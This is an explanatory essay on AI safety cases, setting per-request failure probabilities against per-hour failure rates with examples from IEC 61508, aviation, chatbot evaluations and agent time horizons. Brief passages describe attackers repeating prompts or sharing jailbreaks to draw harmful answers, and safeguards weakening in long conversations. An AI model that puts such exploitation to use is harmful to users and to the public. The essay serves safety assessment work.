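# Combining per-request and per-time failure measures in AI safety cases

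## Safety cases and the two ways of counting failures

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A developer usually writes one before a major decision, such as whether to release a product, and a reviewer checks it before it goes to the decision-makers. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, regulators must approve a safety case before they license anyone to build or operate a facility. Interest in safety cases for AI is more recent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term for a structured argument that an AI system is safe in the specific setting where its developer trains or deploys it, which is close to the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56.

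Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with the specific design rules that developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to follow to assure safety, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. The reader of a safety case instead assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Critics of safety cases argue that an adequate one is very hard to write or review, so a weak one gives false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

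### Claims and evidence

The top claim of a safety case is that the system is safe enough. This claim follows if all of its subclaims are true, and evidence such as test results, expert reviews or operating records supports each subclaim. The case must also state its scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are running.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case for a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time). Their top claim is that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, which they define as a probability of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The subclaims are that the system lacks each of several dangerous capabilities. For evidence they list a report on how the developer identified the risks, the results of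 consulting experts on where the limits should lie, the developer's own evaluations, reports from outside testers who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and a forecast of how far later improvements might raise the system's capabilities. They offer the example to illustrate the form of a safety case and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

Developers of more capable systems can no longer claim that their systems are too weak to do serious harm, so they might argue instead that safeguards prevent it. A safeguard is a component that checks requests, outputs or actions and blocks dangerous ones. This argument needs a new kind of subclaim, for example that a filter lets through fewer than one in a thousand dangerous questions (an invented figure).

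Much of the material in a safety case is not quantitative. AISI expects safety cases for AI to draw on conceptual and mathematical arguments for why a method works, on the failure of well-motivated attackers to break it, and on facts about the company and the setting. Numbers matter most when the top claim contains one. In the sketch above, risk is measured per year in the top claim, but failures are measured per question in the subclaim about the filter.

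### Failures per request and failures per unit of time

A request is one input for an AI system to handle. It can be a message, a whole conversation or a task, but in this section it is a single message. The failure probability per request, p, is the chance that a request drawn from real use ends in the failure in question. It depends on both the system and the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the requests the system receives in real use. The failure rate, λ (lambda), is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time. The analyst chooses how to measure operating time, for example in calendar hours or in hours that an agent spends working. Because p is a probability, it cannot exceed one, but λ can, as when a system is expected to fail three times a year.

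The simplest model for p is the Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with two possible outcomes and the same probability of failure each time. Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* (1713) illustrates it with an urn. Suppose the urn holds 999 white balls and one black ball, and drawing the black ball counts as a failure. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and stirs before drawing again, so every draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. If they kept the first ball and it was white, the chance of failure on the next draw would rise to 1 in 999, and the trials would no longer form a Bernoulli process.

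An ordinary program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time, so chance enters only through which input arrives next. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* represents this with an urn in which each ball stands for one run of the program. The ball is labeled with the input, and it is black if the output departed from the specification. Frequent inputs have more balls in the urn. The model holds only if each run starts from the same initial state, since data left in memory by earlier runs could change the odds.

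The formula follows in three steps. One request passes without failure with probability 1 − p. If the requests are independent, meaning that one failure tells us nothing about whether another will occur, then n requests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is, for illustration, 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 requests is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance is below 100% even though the expected number of failures is exactly one, because some batches of 1,000 requests contain two or more failures and others contain none.

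For failures in time the simplest model is the Poisson process, in which events occur one by one at a constant rate λ and the past has no influence on the future. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, spells out this second condition, which statisticians call memorylessness: given that a system has not failed so far, its chance of failing in the next hour is the same whether it has been running for a day or a year. To get the formula, cut an operating time t into m short slices, each with a failure chance of about λt/m. The chance that all the slices pass is (1 − λt/m)^m, and as the slices grow shorter this approaches e^(−λt), where e is the constant 2.718... The chance of at least one failure in time t is therefore:

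1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose an agent causes an average of two failures a year and runs for three months. Then λt is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%.

The slicing makes the two models look the same. *No Non-Trivial Poisson Process is at the Same Time a Non-Trivial Bernoulli* reports that some members of a group revising a software standard proposed connecting the models because of this resemblance, and it rejects the idea. The slices are used only for calculation, whereas requests are real events that arrive when users send them. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that no parameter of a Bernoulli process involves time. Someone could draw from the urn once a second or once a year, and p would be the same. Calculating a yearly figure also requires knowing how many requests arrive in a year.

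### The AI system as hazard and as safeguard

Engineers have long used both measures. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, grades safety functions on four safety integrity levels (SILs). It defines each level twice, once for functions that rarely have to act and once for functions that act often or all the time.

| Safety integrity level | Rarely needed: probability of dangerous failure per demand | Often or always active: dangerous failures per hour |
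|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A demand is a request or situation in which a safety function has to act. Ladkin gives the example of protection systems in nuclear power plants. Such a system starts from a fixed state, reads the plant's measurements over a short period, reacts if it must, and resets. A fault that would make it fail does no damage while the reactor runs normally, so the useful figure is the share of demands on which it fails. The disturbances that create those demands arise during operation, and engineers count them over time. The *Guidelines for Analysis of Data Related to Aging of Nuclear Power Plant* likewise assign the binomial distribution, which counts failures in a series of Bernoulli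 trials, to failures on demand, and the Poisson distribution to initiating events, the disturbances that can set off an accident.

An AI system can be the source of a hazard or the safeguard against one. An agent that maintains a company's databases day and night, with permission to change and delete records, is a source of hazard. It might wipe a set of backups at any hour, without anyone having sent it a dangerous request. Its operator will want to know the rate of such failures, per month or per thousand hours of running. A classifier is a safeguard if it screens the questions reaching a chat assistant and has to stop those that seek instructions for making a nerve agent. The hazard comes from the person asking, and a question about bread recipes makes no demand on the classifier. The relevant measure is therefore its probability of failure per demand, which is the share of dangerous questions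 it lets through.

Even when time isn't measured, the failure probability depends on which requests are counted. In a hypothetical example, a classifier receives 10,000 requests, ten of which are dangerous, and misses one of the ten. Its failure probability is 1 in 10,000 per request, but 1 in 10 per demand, where only dangerous requests count as demands. Confusing the two produces an error of a factor of a thousand.

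The same classifier may also block a student's harmless chemistry question. This failure of helpfulness wastes the student's time and may lose the company a customer, but it does not belong in a count of safety failures, just as the figures in IEC 61508 cover only dangerous failures. Wrongly refusing a question from a parent whose child has swallowed bleach, however, could harm the child and would count as a safety failure. A safety case therefore has to define its failures by the harm they can lead to.

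A system's role suggests which measure to use but does not determine it. A chat assistant that states the wrong dose of a medicine is the source of a hazard, but the harm comes from a single answer, so a probability per request describes it well. A monitor that must watch an agent's every action is a safeguard, but it works continuously, so under IEC 61508 it would belong in the right-hand column of the table. One model can also fill both roles. A chat model that knows how to make a poison and has learned to refuse such questions is both the possible source of the dangerous answer and the first safeguard against it.

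### Targets in hours and years, results in prompts

Regulators almost always state acceptable risk per unit of time. In aviation, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of large aircraft, ties the permitted probability of a failure condition to its severity. A condition that would kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The figure is 10⁻⁷ for a condition that might seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and 10⁻⁵ for one that significantly reduces safety margins. The FAA treats these values as guidelines. Meeting them is some evidence of safety but may not be enough, and a manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

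Nuclear engineers count failures per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. NRC (1997) records that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff proposed values of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for a large early release of radioactive material, to help them judge proposed changes to a plant's licence. Buhl and colleagues' figure for their AI example, 10⁻⁷ per year, is also a rate over time.

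Evaluations of AI systems commonly measure failures per request rather than per unit of time. The tester runs the model on a set of prompts and reports the share on which it fails. In a hypothetical test of 2,000 dangerous prompts, a model that answered three would have a failure rate of 0.15%. This rate includes no measure of time, and it would be the same whether the model had a hundred users or a hundred million.

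*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) compares the accuracy of image classifiers with the safety targets of several industries. The best classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, included the right label among their five best guesses about 99% of the time, an error probability of roughly 0.01 per image. For road vehicles, the paper cites a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour. Relating the two figures requires knowing how many images the car processes per hour. If it processed ten images a second, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would process 36,000 an hour and make an expected 360 errors. Goldman and Tsotsos grant that many such errors would be harmless and that other parts of the car might catch the rest, so estimating the risk per hour also requires the probability that an error leads to harm.

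A widely used chat assistant can fail often even if its failure rate per request is low. If it fails once in a million requests and receives a million requests a day, it will fail once a day on average, or 365 times a year. By the Bernoulli formula, the chance of at least one failure on any given day is 63%. Whether that is tolerable depends on the failure, since a rude answer does less harm than a usable recipe for poison. What must be true of the requests, the failures and the safeguards for a safety case to combine evidence counted per request with failures counted over time into a sound claim about risk per year?

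## Failure probability per request

The failure probability per request, p, is an average over all the requests a system might receive. Every request has its own chance of failure, and frequent requests weigh more in the average than rare ones:

p = Σ Q(x) · θ(x)

The sum runs over every possible request x. Q is the operational profile, so Q(x) is the probability that the next request is x. θ(x) (theta) is the probability that a sampled answer to x fails. In this section, a request is a single message unless otherwise stated.

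In an invented example, a pharmacy's chat assistant receives three kinds of question. Questions about opening hours make up 90% of the messages and never lead to a dangerous answer. Questions about side effects make up 9%, and one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. Questions about children's doses make up the last 1%, and one answer in 50 is dangerous. Then p is 0.9 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00029, or about 3 in 10,000. Questions about children's doses cause more than two thirds of the failures. If their share doubled to 2% and the share of questions about opening hours fell to 89%, p would rise to 0.00049 without any change to the assistant.

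In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) credit the operational profile to a 1993 article by the software engineer John Musa and use it to define the chance that an image classifier mislabels its next input. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) applies the same idea to chatbots. Two people who use the same model can face different failure probabilities because they ask it different things, and they may also disagree about what counts as a failure.

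### Chance in the requests and in the answers

IEC 61508 divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures, and classes all software failures as systematic. Some argue from this that statistics has no role in analysing software failures. In *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, Ladkin rejects this argument because even if a program always fails on the same inputs, those inputs may arrive at random.

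For such a program θ(x) is either 0 or 1, and p is the combined share of the requests on which the program fails. Language models add a second source of chance. A model writes its answer piece by piece and usually picks each piece at random from the likely continuations, so it may refuse a request once and give a dangerous answer when the same request is repeated. θ(x) can then take any value between 0 and 1. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero the model should always pick the most likely piece, though in practice answers can still vary.

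Two very different models can have the same p. Imagine that model A always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, while model B fails one time in 1,000 on every prompt. If all prompts are equally common, p is 0.001 for both. Now someone picks one prompt at random and sends it ten times, each time in a new session. Model A fails only if the person happened to pick a bad prompt, so the chance of at least one failure is still 0.1%. For model B it is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1.0%. The general formula for k tries of one random prompt is:

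Σ Q(x) · [1 − (1 − θ(x))^k]

The result for any model with the same p lies between these two extremes. Both models have an expected 0.01 failures in ten tries, but model A's failures come ten at a time, while model B's nearly always come one at a time. If each try used a different random prompt, both models would have a 1.0% chance of at least one failure. The Bernoulli formula therefore works for fresh draws from the operational profile but can overstate the risk from repeating the same prompt.

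The difference also matters for security. An attacker can make model B fail just by repeating any prompt, since 1,000 tries give a 63% chance of success. Repeating a harmless prompt doesn't work on model A, but an attacker who finds a bad prompt can use it successfully every time and share it with others.

### Sampling the same prompt a hundred times

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimated θ by sending models the same prompts many times. The method is modeled on electronics testing, where engineers use heat, voltage and vibration to bring out failures sooner. Broadwater took about 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and weapons, and sent them to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. In a shallow run, which imitated normal benchmark practice,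 each model answered every prompt three times at temperature zero. In a deep run, each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

In the shallow run the models scored between about 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1, with Gemma at 0.978 and GPT-OSS at 0.989. In the deep run at temperature zero, 19.5% of Gemma's answers failed and 7.8% of GPT-OSS's. How far apart the two models are depends on the definition of failure:

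| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Also answers without an explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Also incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% |

The last row mixes failures of safety with failures of helpfulness. About 6% of GPT-OSS's answers were gibberish, which is useless but rarely dangerous. The middle row also counts some harmless answers as failures, because the judge had to fail any answer that did not explicitly refuse a harmful prompt. The first row is closest to what a safety case needs, and Gemma's rate in that row is about four times GPT-OSS's.

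Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides failures which repeated sampling reveals. This is true of individual prompts. A prompt with a θ of 1% has a 97% chance of passing three tries but only a 37% chance of passing 100, so every model had fewer prompts with no failures in the deep run. But it is not true of the average failure probability, since three answers per prompt give a noisier estimate than 100 do, not a systematically lower one. The shallow run gave full marks for a safe answer, half marks for a safe answer without an explicit refusal and nothing for a harmful one. Scored this way, Gemma's answers in the deep run would have received about 0.88, well below the 0.978 from the shallow run. The number of samples probably cannot explain so large a gap, so something else must have differed between the runs.

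Higher sampling temperatures did not reliably lead to more failures. Between temperatures of 0 and 0.8, the failure rates of three models barely changed, and GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to about 3%.

Broadwater also multiplies the failure rates by the number of queries to get about 19,500 expected failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. This figure applies to queries with the same mix of hazardous prompts as the test, whereas most chatbot users ask about other things. Broadwater accepts that the estimates hold only for the test's operational profile. He also treats repeated answers as independent, and warns that the margins of error may be too narrow if server conditions affect many answers at once.

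### When a measured p carries over to real use

A test measures p for real use only if its requests match real use. In a preliminary run with a different set of safety prompts, Gemma failed about 5.5% of the time at temperature zero, compared with 19.5% in the main run. Even if a test covers the right topics, its wording can make the estimate wrong. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of the model LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. If x stands for a question rather than its exact text, θ(x) has to average over the ways users phrase it, and the tester must know how common each phrasing is. Attackers' requests are even harder to match because attackers respond to the system. If someone posts a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) on a forum, thousands of people may copy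 it, changing Q overnight without changing θ.

The model must not change either, but a developer can replace it without changing its name. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), automated graders scored an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about mental health. Its responses complied with the company's standards 92% of the time, against 27% for the version of GPT-5 released that August. An August estimate of p for such conversations would have been badly out of date by October. A new filter, search tool or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can also alter θ. Zhao therefore recommends that developers who make a claim about reliability specify the version of the whole service and the changes that would require a new assessment.

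The estimate also depends on identifying failures correctly. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's responses to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Small errors of judgement matter most when failures are rare. Suppose p is 0.001, and a judge catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable answers (all invented figures). The judge will report a failure rate of 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 1.1%, which is about eleven times the true value. More test prompts will not correct this error. Agreement between judges does not prove them right either, since they may share the same bias.

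Like the urn model, the formula also assumes that earlier requests don't affect later ones. But in a conversation, a chatbot's response can depend on earlier messages. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but respond badly many messages later. A test of single messages would miss this failure.

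One remedy is to count larger units than requests. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) count tasks, each of which can contain several related prompts. They assume that each task starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones. Failures within a task can then depend on one another without invalidating the calculation. They exclude agents whose memory or tools carry information from one task to the next, because those agents' tasks are not independent.

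Whatever the unit, it has to stay the same throughout the argument. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across several messages, so a conversation may go badly wrong even though each answer would look acceptable by itself. Counting conversations, however, requires defining where each one begins and ends. In Zhao's example of a customer-support chatbot that handles billing disputes, a conversation begins with a new dispute and ends when the customer receives an adequate answer, gives up, goes to a human or reaches a limit on the number of turns. The assessor has to decide in advance which of these endings count as failures, and whether a customer who gives up and starts again the next day has had one conversation or two.

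### Shares of messages and shares of users

The choice of unit can change a figure several times over even when the underlying events are the same. In October 2025 OpenAI published initial estimates of how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of a mental health crisis or of emotional reliance on the chatbot:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
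| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. The two figures in the second row are less comparable, because the figure for users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

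The share of users differs from the share of messages because a user counts as affected after sending just one such message, however many others they send. Suppose 1,000 users each send 50 messages a week, and five of the 50,000 messages show signs of a crisis. That is 0.01% of messages. If all five came from one person, 0.1% of users would be affected, and if they came from five people, 0.5% would be. Converting one share into the other therefore requires knowing how these messages are distributed among users. The share of users also depends on the length of the period measured. Over a month, each user would have more opportunities to send such a message, so the share of users could rise even if the share of messages stayed the same.

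These percentages measure how often ChatGPT needs to respond with care, which makes them closer to a count of demands. None of them is a failure probability. Calculating p would also require the chance that ChatGPT responds badly on such an occasion. OpenAI's automated graders found that the updated GPT-5 complied with the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. Multiplying the remaining 9% by the 0.05% of messages in the table would be a mistake, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and says that the error rates do not represent average use.

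### Attack success rates

The same caution applies to an attack success rate, which is the share of a benchmark's attacks that draw a harmful answer from the model. If B(x) is prompt x's share of the benchmark, the attack success rate is Σ B(x) · θ(x), which is the formula for p with the benchmark's mix of prompts in place of the operational profile. A model with an attack success rate of 20% could have a p of one in 100,000 if hardly anyone sends such prompts. If the benchmark counts an attack as successful when any one of ten tries works, the rate also includes the effect of retries.

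Testing with difficult prompts is useful because it exposes faults that developers can then fix. Zhao calls this debug testing and distinguishes it from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. Fixing many faults can have little effect on the failure rate. A study of nine large IBM software products found that about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only about once every 5,000 years on average. In Zhao's illustration, removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Likewise, a long list of successful attacks is a poor guide to how often failures will occur. However, p does not account for the severity of failures, so a developer may want to fix a rare fault first if it could cause a disaster.

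Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. They object to calling these rates probabilities of unsafe behaviour. To make the rates better reflect real use, they propose taking each category of harmful prompts and multiplying the share that a model does not refuse by the share of real requests that fall into that category. They use WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, for the second share.

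Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of the benchmark's prompts about self-harm, a category with a prevalence of 0.05% in WildChat. Multiplying the unrefused share by the prevalence gives 0.022 × 0.0005, or about one unrefused request in every 90,000. For sexual content, the model refused 84.8% of prompts and the prevalence was 5.93%, which gives about one in 110. (The paper's printed figure is lower, at 0.0012, but its own formula gives 0.0090.) The share of unrefused prompts is about seven times higher for sexual content than for self-harm, but the estimated frequency in use is about 800 times higher. These estimates assume that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts in the same category. They also count all unrefused requests, not all of which lead to harm.

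### Modelling the operating environment

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, takes this kind of weighting further by building a statistical model of the whole environment in which a system will operate. He works on image recognition, especially for driverless trains, but introduces the problem with a program that tells cats from dogs. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and weighting by that ratio gives the correct accuracy for Germany, 90.7%.

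To build the model, an engineer lists what the system may encounter, such as types of track, signals, weather and people, and the features each may have. The combinations of features divide all possible situations into classes, and each class needs a probability. For example, if three sevenths of the animal pictures show a dog and a third of those dogs are black, one seventh of the pictures should show a black dog. A railway has far too many combinations to enter every probability by hand. In Wiesbrock's method, the engineer instead enters how common each feature is by itself and describes how the features influence one another, and an algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities.

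Testers can draw new test cases from this model, or they can sort old test results into its classes and weight each class by its probability. The calculation uses the formula for p, with classes of situations in place of single requests. It works best if the failure probability is about the same throughout each class, so Wiesbrock would keep dividing the classes until that is likely. He admits that this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that even a rough model of the environment is better than none.

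Weighting cannot make up for missing evidence. If the old tests include no pictures taken in fog, weighting them cannot show how the system performs in fog. An average can also hide a higher risk to one group. In Wiesbrock's example, a train is allowed to miss a person on the track in at most one case in 10⁸. It misses people with light skin in one case in 10¹⁰ and people with dark skin in two cases in 10⁸. If both groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the limit, although the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. He therefore calls for a separate estimate for each group.

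This method would be harder to apply to language models than to trains. People can ask a chatbot about anything, and Sclar and colleagues' experiment with prompt formats suggests that requests with the same meaning may still have very different failure probabilities. Where nobody knows the exact frequencies, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible operational profiles. For the pharmacy's assistant, the developer might know only that questions about children's doses make up between 1% and 2% of messages, with questions about opening hours making up the difference. Then p would lie between 0.00029 and 0.00049, and a cautious safety case would use the higher figure.

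## Failure rate per unit of time

A failure rate per unit of time suits systems that can fail at any hour without a new request, such as the database agent described earlier. In this section, a request means a whole task. Engineers use two rates, and both depend on what counts as an hour.

### Hazard rate and failure frequency

The hazard rate, z(t), multiplied by a short time Δt gives the probability that a system fails between t and t + Δt, given that it has survived until t. The failure frequency, w(t), is the expected number of failures per hour at time t, whether or not the system has failed before. It therefore includes repeat failures of systems that broke down earlier and went back into service.

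Suppose an operator starts 1,000 agents at once, each with a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per hour, and leaves every failed agent switched off (all figures are invented). After 20 hours, about 135 agents are still running, and they fail at 13.5 per hour. The failure frequency is then 0.0135 per hour for each of the original 1,000 agents, although the survivors' hazard rate is still 0.1 per hour. If the operator restarted each failed agent immediately, about 100 would fail every hour, and the failure frequency would equal the hazard rate. If each restart took ten hours, an agent would run for ten hours on average before each ten-hour restart, so its long-run failure frequency would be 0.05 per hour.

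IEC 61508 limits the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* quotes the standard's definition of this frequency as the average of w(t) over a given period. A note in the standard warns against confusing it with the failure rate, which is the standard's term for the hazard rate. When a safety function is the last layer of protection, the engineer instead calculates the probability that the function fails at least once by time T, then divides it by T. If the hazard rate is constant and repair is immediate, the failure frequency and the hazard rate both equal the λ of the Poisson process.

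### When the rate is not constant

Using a constant λ means assuming that the failure rate is the same in the hundredth hour of a run as in the first, and the same in December as in January.

Long contexts can violate the first assumption. An agent that works for days accumulates instructions, tool results and its own earlier mistakes, all of which can influence what it does next. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which suggests that the hazard rate may rise during a run. The rate could also fall, for instance if most failures come from misunderstanding the task and show up early.

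Updates can violate the second assumption, just as they can make an estimate of p out of date. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* treats changed software as a new item, because changing the design is not a repair in the usual engineering sense.

The failure rate rises as use grows, even if the system stays the same. The chat assistant in the earlier example, which failed once a day, would fail 365 times a year with steady use. If its use grew by 10% a month from January (an invented figure), it would fail about 2.9 times a day in December and about 650 times over the year.

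The failure rate can jump when an attacker publishes a working jailbreak and drop when the developer blocks it. A yearly average would be far too low for the week after publication.

A changing rate does not rule out a calculation. The analyst adds up the hazard rate over the whole period, and the chance of at least one failure by time t is:

1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ z(u) du)

If the hazard rate is 0.001 per hour for 100 hours and 0.005 for the next 50, the sum is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, and the chance of failure is about 30%. The rate in each stretch is hard to know, particularly for future stretches.

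### Choosing a clock

Regulators and the public use calendar time, which does not reflect how much a system does. Operating hours are the time each copy is switched on, summed over all copies. Agent-hours count only the time agents spend working on tasks. Human working time measures a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it, regardless of how long the agent takes.

To compare the clocks, imagine three assistants with the same failure probability, 1 in 10,000 per task. Each runs as a single copy that is always on, and each task would take a person half an hour. The first assistant completes 100 tasks an hour, 24 hours a day. The second works at the same speed but has tasks for only six hours a day. The third completes 200 tasks an hour, 24 hours a day. The figures are invented.

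| Assistant | Failures per calendar or operating hour | Failures per agent-hour | Failures per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always busy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Idle 18 hours a day | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Twice as fast | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The idle assistant looks four times safer than the busy one per calendar hour, but a user who gives either one a task runs the same risk. The fast assistant fails twice as often per hour as the busy one because it does twice as much work. Given the same number of tasks, it would finish them in half the day and cause the same number of failures.

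The figures in the table are all correct. People affected by the failures care about the number per year, and the idle assistant does cause fewer. But it would be a mistake to apply its calendar rate to a busier deployment. A safety case can avoid this by measuring the failure rate per unit of the exposure that failures depend on, then multiplying by the expected exposure. If failures come from the work, the unit is tasks or agent-hours. If an intruder could steal an agent's passwords at any time, even while the agent is idle, operating hours fit better.

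Exposure can grow quickly. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian technology news article, reports that OpenAI's agents went from working 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once. If the failure rate per agent-hour had stayed the same, the expected number of failures per calendar day would have risen about elevenfold.

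A hundred agents running for ten hours each log a total of 1,000 agent-hours, the same as one agent running for 1,000 hours. The two records are equivalent only if the hazard rate is constant and the copies fail independently. For example, a fault that appears only after 50 hours would not show up in the ten-hour runs.

Some researchers count steps instead of hours. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates the chance, at each step, that an agent makes a certain kind of claim, given that it has not made one before. The claim ends the run, and an agent that reaches step 20 without one counts as having survived to that step. A step count does not depend on hardware speed but does depend on how the software around the model divides the work.

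METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has made human working time the most prominent of these clocks, though it is the least familiar. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person two hours seldom takes an agent two hours. METR also doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because someone could split them up and solve them in parallel.

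Human task time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human times with the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 models. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, so moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for the models than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change METR's results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) leaves some fields out of its main analysis because human time predicts success in them so poorly.

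### Risks per flight and per flight hour

Aviation has long had a version of the clock problem. The FAA's guideline for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but some dangers, such as landing gear failing to come down, arise once per flight, however long it lasts.

MathPages' *Regulating Risk* converts such a risk to an hourly rate by dividing the probability per flight by the average length of a flight. Suppose the landing gear fails disastrously on one flight in 10⁸. The rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour for an airline whose flights average ten hours, and 10⁻⁸ per hour for one whose flights average one hour. Only the first airline meets the guideline, although passengers on both face the same danger on each flight.

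Other risks grow faster than the length of the flight. If an aircraft has two independent engines that can each fail at a constant rate, and only the loss of both is disastrous, the risk is roughly proportional to the square of the flight time. A flight four times as long is then about 16 times as likely to end in disaster. For such risks, using the average flight length underestimates the total, because the longest flights add a disproportionate amount of risk. For a realistic mix of flight lengths, MathPages finds the error to be small, about 9% for two failures and 27% for three. The error is larger when a fleet flies mostly very short and very long routes, and an operator of AI agents might have a similar mix of short and long tasks.

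Dividing the failure probability per mission by the average mission length gives the failure rate per hour, but only if the average isn't weighted by operating time. MathPages gives an example of 1,000 missions, half lasting one hour and half lasting nine. The average mission lasts five hours, but a mission under way at a random moment is probably a nine-hour one, and the average weighted by operating time is 8.2 hours. If 1% of missions fail regardless of length (an invented figure), ten failures occur in 5,000 hours, or 0.002 per hour. Dividing 1% by 8.2 hours gives about 0.0012 per hour, which is too low.

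### Failures at the start and failures along the way

An agent can have both kinds of risk. It may misread its instructions or open the wrong customer's account at the start, and it may also make a dangerous mistake at any point afterwards. Let a be the chance of failing at the start and λ the constant hazard rate from then on. The agent gets through the start with probability 1 − a and through the next t hours with probability e^(−λt). The chance that a task of length t fails is therefore:

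1 − (1 − a)e^(−λt)

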